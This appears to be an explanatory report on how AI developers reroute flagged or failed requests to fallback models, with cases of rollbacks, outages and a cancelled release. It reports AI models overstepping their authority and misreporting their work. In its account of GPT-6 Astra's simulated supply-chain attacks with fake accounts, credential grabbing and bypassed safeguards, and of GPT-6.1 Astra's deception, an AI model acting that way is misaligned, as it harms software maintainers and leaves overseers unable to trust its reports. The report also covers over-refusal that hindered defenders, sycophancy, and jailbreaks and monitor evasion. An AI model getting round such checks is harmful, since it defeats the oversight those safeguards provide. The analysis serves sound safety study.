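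It is unknown whether any company drops safety checks under load. In a related case, Anthropic's API takes the cautious option of returning a refusal if a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is overloaded, according to Bricken and colleagues. That rule does not cover an overloaded classifier.

Classification can fall behind, as it did in Meta's system. One model in that system classifies posts and live video, and over one month the two lowest-priority groups of items met their deadlines only 69% to 83% of the time. Novotny and colleagues don't describe it as a safety classifier, and a late label on an old post is much less serious than a missing check on a chatbot's answer. AI companies could answer both questions from their own logs by comparing the minutes before an outage with the minutes during it. They would need to count the requests that skipped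 the classifiers as well as those flagged, because a drop in flagged requests could mean either fewer attacks or fewer checks.

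## Developers' records of rerouting flagged requests

A safety fallback is supposed to send only dangerous requests to the weaker model, whereas an outage can send it almost any request. The effect of a safety fallback therefore depends heavily on the classifier that identifies dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their systems and published some test results, but they have disclosed much less about how many honest users have their requests rerouted.

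### How Anthropic reroutes a request

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 for hacking in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of prohibited hacking conversations, imitations of the jailbreaks it worried about most, and attacks that its own automated systems had produced. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

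When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps rerun it on an older Opus model, show a notice and label the answer with the model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus. Users can switch back to Fable 5 at any time, but Anthropic suggests editing the flagged message first, because it stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again.

API customers who haven't turned on the fallback get a refusal, which Anthropic returns as a technically successful response that names the kind of danger. If the request was blocked before any output, the response contains no answer, so software that checks only for errors could show users a blank reply. Customers can write their own retry instead, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* limits the discount on retries to approved models. For Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, these are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

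Researchers also have to check that the fallback is working. The UK AISI's testing software displays a warning and ignores its fallback setting when it accesses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In those tests, Fable 5 refuses flagged requests instead of passing them to another model, so the results don't reflect the service that most app users get.

### What falls back and what doesn't

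The table shows Anthropic's rules in late 2026. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 follow the same rules as Fable 5.

| Kind of request | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits and other offensive hacking | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Routine security work, such as checking source code for flaws | Allowed, but often falls back | Allowed | Allowed |
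| Biology with both good and harmful uses, such as virology | Much of it falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Certain work on building advanced language models | Falls back to Opus 5 | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Even without a fallback, Opus 5 does not answer every question about biology. Anthropic has long used classifiers on its recent models to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5's newer classifiers cover far more of biology, because Anthropic was no longer certain that the narrow blocks were enough. It was concerned that well-resourced groups might use the model for high-risk research, and that models had become better at real scientific work.

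When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged requests on every subject went to Opus 4.8, including suspected attempts to distill Fable 5 into a competing model. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract Fable 5's reasoning instead of rerouting them.

Flagged biology requests now go to a stronger model than they did in June. Anthropic considers Opus 5 better at biology than Opus 4.8, but less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, so Anthropic put it behind biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. In effect, Anthropic sets a limit on ability and lets a model below it answer flagged requests. This makes sense if the main danger is original research. It offers less protection against people who lack only specialist knowledge, as the earlier virology scores suggest.

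### How often Fable 5 falls back

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It didn't report how many of the flagged sessions were harmless.

If attacks are rare, most flagged sessions must come from honest users. Suppose the classifiers flag 5% of sessions, one session in 1,000 is a real attack, and the classifiers catch every attack. Then only 2% of flagged sessions are attacks, compared with 10% of flagged requests in the earlier calculation. With the same invented error rates as before, and one request per session, sending 1,000 flagged requests to the weak model would prevent 0.3 successful hard attacks and add about 16 unnoticed errors. The switch would be worthwhile only if a successful attack were about 50 times as harmful as an error, rather than ten times. This is still plausible for a serious cyberattack, but not for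 most minor misuse.

The 5% figure is also an average, and rates vary widely between users. A novelist may never see the notice, while a security engineer may see it daily. At launch, Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry questions to a fallback model, and it still advises professional biologists against using Fable models for research.

### How much of the protection comes from the classifiers

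Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in the tests behind that conclusion. An attacker who does evade them gets help from the stronger model, because the request isn't rerouted.

Other tests did include evasion. The automated attacker completed 5% of its hacking tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with the older Opus 4.7. An outside partner gave Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and the partner found its safeguards more robust than those of any other model tested, including Opus 4.8. The stronger model with strict classifiers was therefore harder to misuse than the weaker model with looser ones.

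The harm formula can separate what the classifiers contribute from what the weaker model contributes. If m is the share of malicious requests that the classifiers miss,

harm with fallback = m × harm from the strong model + (1 − m) × harm from the weak model

If flagged requests are refused instead of rerouted, the second term is zero. The table applies this to the earlier estimates for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. The assumptions are that the classifiers miss 5% of malicious requests and that each model treats missed and flagged requests alike.

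| Successes per 100 malicious requests | Working Firefox exploit | Reproducing a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no classifiers | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Strong model, flagged requests refused | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong model, flagged requests sent to Opus 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Opus 4.8 for everything | 0.4 | 3.7 |

For the Firefox exploit, the classifiers and the fallback together remove about nine-tenths of the harm, and refusing flagged requests would remove only slightly more. For the easier task, the fallback restores nearly half of the harm that the classifiers prevented. On both tasks, Fable 5 with a fallback allows somewhat more harm than Opus 4.8 alone, because the requests that the classifiers miss go to a stronger model. Anthropic's claim of no extra uplift is therefore right only if the classifiers miss almost nothing.

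However, attackers can usually choose Opus 4.8 themselves. While they can, refusing their requests to Fable 5 mostly adds the step of switching models. Refusal would protect much more if Anthropic also gave Opus 4.8 stricter classifiers.

In a public competition run by Anthropic and Gray Swan, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. About 100,000 attempts produced only two jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. The automated attacker had gotten Opus 4.8 to complete more than half of its tasks when the model had only default safeguards. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the contestants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block or automate their attacks through the API. But such a large difference for the same model suggests that the classifiers matter more than the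 model's weakness.

The stricter safeguards can still fail. The testing company Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite them, after spending five days adapting an earlier method. The UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking, and about two more days to get it to carry out several steps of an attack. It had not reliably gotten the model to carry out a whole attack when Anthropic released it. The institute cautioned that its testing was too short, and its methods too new, for these times to measure how robust the safeguards are. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

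The classifiers also do little to prevent misuse outside the subjects they cover. On plain harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time with its classifiers and model switching active. Mythos 5, without those safeguards, did so 2.9% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error.

### OpenAI's rerouting and its current policy

In February 2026, OpenAI was rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The company expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic, but the checks applied to whole accounts. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity.

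Checking an account's history affects risk differently from checking each request separately. It makes it harder for an attacker to split a job into innocent-looking requests, because the check includes earlier ones. But it also moves a flagged programmer's ordinary work to the weaker model, as an outage would, which leads to more errors in that work without preventing any attacks.

OpenAI's API policy no longer relies on rerouting. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off access to models rated "High" or "Critical" when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and the customer's software then receives an error. If a business hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole business because of one user's activity. OpenAI can also block individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain.

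OpenAI still reroutes some requests in its other products. In November 2026, it listed a switch to a fallback model among the safety messages that users might see, along with blocks and delays. If an account sends enough risky requests about hacking or biology, OpenAI may temporarily apply its extra GPT-5.6 checks to everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This makes Astra stricter with those users while keeping the newer model's safety training, which a fallback would lose. In one cybersecurity test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to Fortune (2026). On those figures, falling back from Astra to Sol would raise compliance with such requests from 8.5% to 41%. The switch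 would reduce harm only for attacks where Sol's help worked less than about a fifth as often as Astra's.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that false alarms from Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An engineer whose task stops halfway might well prefer a weaker model that finishes it.

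### Sending people in distress to a stronger model

In September 2025, OpenAI decided to move some conversations to a more capable model instead of a smaller one. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would switch the user from a fast chat model to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) justified this with tests in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

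The arrangement lasted about a month in that form. On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI then began sending distressed users of its automatic mode and its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. It considered Instant as good as GPT-5 thinking at answering these users, according to release notes quoted in DigitPatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*.

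In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic router for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, which ended its special handling of distress for those users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, and it justified dropping the safety feature by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests.

Within three months, OpenAI first sent distressed users to a stronger model, then sent them to a retrained fast model, and then left many of them with the default model. If its tests are right, the fast model's original problem was its training, not a lack of ability. But the tests measure how well answers meet OpenAI's own standards, not whether users were better off.

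### Security teams that lose the strong model

Fallbacks and refusals can also make an attack worse by slowing down the defenders. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but they refused, so it switched to a Chinese open model, according to Fortune. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says this delayed the response. It calls the time defenders lose to such refusals a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers avoid it because they can use open models that rarely refuse.

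A fallback would have helped Hugging Face only if the weaker model had not refused the work. The calculation for honest users includes only wrong answers, but during a break-in, getting no answer or getting a correct one an hour late can do just as much harm.

Cisco Talos suggests that security teams measure how often their models refuse. As one remedy, it proposes fallback software that detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller, unrestricted model that the team controls. Analysts would get their answers, but the software couldn't tell mistaken refusals from correct ones. If malware under investigation contained hidden instructions and the main model refused to follow them, the software might pass them to a model that would obey. A team could reduce this danger by having a person approve each retry and giving the second model no access to live systems.

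The developers mainly respond to such complaints by loosening the safeguards for people they have checked. OpenAI offered its Trusted Access program to security professionals affected by false alarms while it adjusted its classifiers. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 with fewer restrictions for verified security work. Some organizations already in its program can use Opus 5 the same way, but Anthropic has not extended this to Opus 5.5.

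Even verified defenders often have to choose between a more capable model and one that refuses less. In OpenAI's program, now named Daybreak, the ordinary level of access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna but not on the more capable Astra, which keeps its usual safeguards. Choosing Sol or Luna is also a fallback to a weaker model, but its purpose is to get defenders more help, and the program relies heavily on identity checks to keep attackers out.

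OpenAI can block, slow or reroute requests even from customers it has approved. A technical error in its verification process also led it to remove access from some individual accounts, and it asked their owners to apply again. A security team that depends on a particular model should therefore arrange an alternative before an attack begins.

In response to complaints about false alarms, Anthropic said that it made the classifiers broad to release Fable 5 sooner and that it is narrowing them. It updated the biology classifier in August 2026. By September, false alarms were least common in biology, distillation and language-model development, which implies that they were more common in cybersecurity. Anthropic hasn't published the rates. ALICE, one of its outside testers, found that the safeguards blocked borderline security requests inconsistently, so two engineers doing similar work might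 get different models.

### Switches and limits that users couldn't see

Users can adjust to a weaker model only if they know they are using one. In February 2026, a programmer on a paid plan noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The programmer's logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering instead, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user accused the company of locking people out over false alarms. OpenAI planned to add notices of rerouting to all its programming tools, but at first only a test version of one tool had them.

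ChatGPT's switches for sensitive conversations were also easy to miss. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that users had to ask to find out, and that OpenAI had first described the switching as a measure for acute distress and then extended it to sensitive and emotional topics generally.

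Anthropic went further when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the original system card as describing measures that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing advanced language models. Anthropic would not notify users. Fable 5 would still answer, so this was not a fallback, but a researcher could have mistaken deliberately weakened help for the model's best work.

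Anthropic reversed the policy two days later. It told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. According to a company statement reproduced by WinBuzzer (2026), flagged requests of this kind would now fall back to Opus 4.8, as those about hacking and biology already did, and users would see a notice every time. Anthropic kept the restriction because it didn't want Fable 5 to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction entirely.

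Visible notices help attackers, who can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Hidden limits avoid this, but they give users reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including the many that have nothing to do with safeguards. Hidden limits can also mislead safety researchers, who might record a weakened answer as evidence of what the model can do.

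## Reports of rollbacks, cancelled releases, misrouting and outages

When a company withdraws a model, everyone usually loses it at once, so no comparable group of users still has it. If complaints then fall, the cause could be the switch, a patch from the same week or less press attention. Companies also tend to explain why they switched without publishing measurements from afterward. These incidents therefore show what kinds of trouble a switch can cause or end, but they are weak evidence of the size of these effects.

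### The GPT-4o rollback

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was very probably less sycophantic than the update it replaced. But OpenAI's account gave no rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so outsiders have only the company's judgment and the conversations that users posted. Even with good data, it would be hard to tell whether the rollback reduced sycophancy more than the patch OpenAI had made to the model's instructions the night before.

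OpenAI's explanation of the fault suggests that the rollback was a better fix than the patch. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that its changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. New instructions can make such a model flatter people less, but they don't change its training. Both versions were GPT-4o, so the case isn't evidence for using a weaker model.

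The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. When GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI reported in its system card that sycophancy in samples of real conversations was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. That comparison also has no control group, but a change in what people asked is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

### Bringing GPT-4o back after GPT-5

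OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Many users objected, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It remained available until February 2026, when OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

In OpenAI's own tests, the older model was less safe for people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. The updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI picked the conversations for their difficulty, so the figures can't show how many people came to harm.

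Lawsuits contain much stronger claims, which remain allegations. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California that blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions and accused OpenAI of releasing it too hastily. Most of the events in those complaints happened before GPT-5 came out, so the allegations, even if true, concern GPT-4o's original release more than the decision to bring it back. A suit that CBS News reported in January 2026 is more relevant to that decision, because a mother alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged her son's suicide in late 2025, when GPT-5 was already available. OpenAI's averages can't show whether GPT-5 would have answered him differently.

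Comparing the users who went back to GPT-4o with those who stayed on GPT-5 wouldn't show whether going back reduced risk. The people who asked for the old model were probably more attached to it from the start, and taking it away may have carried its own risks.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a developer keeping an older model because the newer one behaved worse. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

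*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It fell short on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users. The combination is worse than either fault alone, because a user who relies on an agent's own report may never learn that it did something unauthorized.

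The Journal didn't identify the two evaluations, and OpenAI gave the press no scores. The public never used the model, so there are no incidents to compare with GPT-6 Astra's. Still, OpenAI gave up a major product a day before its annual developer conference, which is some reason to believe it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make such a decision.

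OpenAI could also have released GPT-6.1 under the monitor for misaligned behavior that it already runs whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. Whether that would have been enough depends on how often the monitor catches an agent that misreports its actions. OpenAI found that even GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

The older model, GPT-6 Astra, was the substitute for about seven weeks at most. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next release, came out on November 17 and has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

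### Faults in the model that OpenAI kept

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which summarizes worrying results for the model that users kept. The tests took place before the model's public release. In a supply-chain attack, a hacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses.

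In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model a hard hacking exercise against a named target, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model, usually Opus 5, simulated the results of every action, so no real systems were at risk. The team ran each of the 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off the classifiers that would normally block hacking to see what the model would attempt.

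In a typical severe run, Astra found that part of the target's software matched a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainer, wrote malicious code and created a fake account. It then submitted the code to the maintainer, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to build trust. In some runs, it used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and the still older GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol misbehaved more often than Astra. In one, built after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went beyond its authorized target. In another, it counted serious misbehavior in simulated internal programming tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source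 Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks in the second test.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | 29% | 6% | 0% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 0% | 48% | – |
| OpenAI: serious flags per 10,000 programming tasks | 6.3 | 13.5 | – |

The test results may differ because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI's programming tasks were mostly routine, while AISI looked for scenarios likely to make a model misbehave. Training may also matter, because a model can do perfectly on a test that resembles its training and still fail on an unfamiliar one. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to that training. It added that finding no failures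 doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

Even in OpenAI's simulation, where Astra was better than Sol in other ways, it searched for login credentials more often, according to Socket. In one flagged run, the model took a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

AISI's result has weaknesses too. Astra sometimes detected that it was in a simulation, and Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks. They also ran a separate analysis of the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often in early testing, which could make it look worse than the other models. That selection probably has little effect on the main result. The exact rate, given in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026), would be 146 of 500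 runs. If 26 of those attacks came from the ten selected scenarios, as in the separate analysis, the rate for the other 90 would still be about 27%.

Some of Sol's restraint could also be a lack of skill. Many runs ended with a model stuck at a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, or unable to get a disposable email address. A weaker model would presumably get stuck more often. It makes no difference to the maintainer of an open-source project whether an agent refrained from attacking or was unable to, but it matters to a company choosing a fallback model, because a model that lacks only the skill to attack may become dangerous once someone gives it better tools.

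Clearer instructions helped about as much as switching to an older model. AISI added one sentence to the task that ruled out everything not on the list of permitted targets. On the ten worst scenarios, attacks fell by 84%, from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (8%). Switching from Astra to the older Sol cut attacks by 78% on the full set. Neither remedy is enough alone, because an 8% attack rate is still far too high for an agent with real internet access.

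In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission before doing something specific, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. If a person were there to refuse, Astra might do much better than these figures suggest. A service that runs agents unattended has no such person, and may be safer with a model that rarely considers the attack.

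Most of the runs began with a compaction message, a summary that replaces the history of earlier work once it gets too long. The model had to take over a stalled task using notes it hadn't written, much as a fallback model does after a handover. Similar summaries played a part in a real incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during testing. A company that hands a failing task to a second model should therefore restate what that model may and may not access or change.

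OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and AISI's findings agree with that comparison. So GPT-5.5 looks like the better fallback when the aim is to keep an agent within its authority, despite its high rate of false answers and its poor results in mental-health conversations.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, not because it had found them less safe than Opus 4.8. It didn't move Fable 5 customers to Opus 4.8 automatically, so presumably some switched while others waited or went to a competitor.

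The suspension reached far more people than Fable 5's ordinary safety fallback, which affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Flagged hacking requests were already going to Opus 4.8, so among attackers, the suspension mainly affected those who could get past the classifiers. Everyone else lost the stronger model for harmless work. Anthropic had reported that the payments company Stripe, an early customer, used Fable 5 to make a code change in a day that would have taken a team over two months.

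Defenders probably lost more than ordinary users, because Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at building working exploits. A team that needed an exploit to prove a flaw was serious would have noticed the difference immediately, unless it could go back to the earlier Mythos Preview.

Moving customers to Opus 4.8 may also have made some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and comparably capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It introduced this rule for business customers of its most capable models, so the rule wouldn't cover their requests to Opus 4.8.

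In the notice on its launch page, Anthropic apologized for the disruption but gave no figures on misuse or errors. It later restored both models, so it could use its own records to check whether the suspension reduced any kind of harm. If so, that harm should have fallen when the models were suspended and risen when they were restored. Seeing both changes would be better evidence than a fall after a single withdrawal, as long as Anthropic accounted for changes in its safeguards and for customers who never returned.

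### Requests that went to the wrong place

On GPT-5's launch day, the part of ChatGPT that chooses between its fast and reasoning models stopped working for several hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI didn't publish how many requests were affected or which model handled them. If the fault sent hard questions to the fast model, GPT-5's system card gives a rough idea of the effect on accuracy. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, 11.6% of the fast model's answers contained a major factual error, compared with 4.8% for the reasoning model.

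The router's effect can't be isolated from that day's complaints because users lost GPT-4o and received a new model with a different manner at the same time. By OpenAI's count, 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers contained a major error, so someone who moved from GPT-4o to the fast GPT-5 model should have gotten fewer false answers, even with the router broken. They may well have still complained about the new model's tone.

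In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic published much better figures about a fault of its own. From August 5, 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

The misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing. An average over all requests doesn't show this difference.

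These users got the right model on the wrong servers, so the episode isn't evidence about whether a weaker model is riskier. Anthropic took about a month to fix the routing fault. Its usual tests missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and two other faults were damaging answers at the same time. A fallback that wrongly sent 1% of requests to a weaker model could plausibly go unnoticed for just as long, unless the company tracked which model answered each request.

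### Outages that may have spread to rivals

When a service fails, its users often fall back on a competitor's app. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for the second time in a day, and Anthropic's Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had trouble the same morning. TechCrunch, in *AI apocalypse? ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down at the same time* (2024), suggested that a rush of people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, but also considered a wider internet problem possible.

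The timing fits both explanations. To tell them apart, Anthropic or Perplexity would have to show that its traffic rose before its errors began. If spillover was the cause, one company's outage can overload another's service, and retries can then prolong the overload. The effects on safety are even less certain, because refusal training, classifiers and account checks differ between providers. Users who switch to a rival's equally strong model also haven't fallen back to a weaker one.

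### Attackers who don't need the provider's model

People who want to misuse AI can also switch providers, even when nothing has failed. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on November 24, 2026. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to other models from illicit resellers. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

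How much misuse a provider can prevent by falling back to another model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found in mid-2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On those figures, a closed model that has been out for more than seven months gives hackers little that they couldn't get from an open model.

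The gap is an average over many tasks, and it may be longer for the hardest exploits. Resold access gives attackers a closed model through someone else's account, so identity checks on the account holder may not stop them, but classifiers that read each request still can. The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, whichever model the attackers used.
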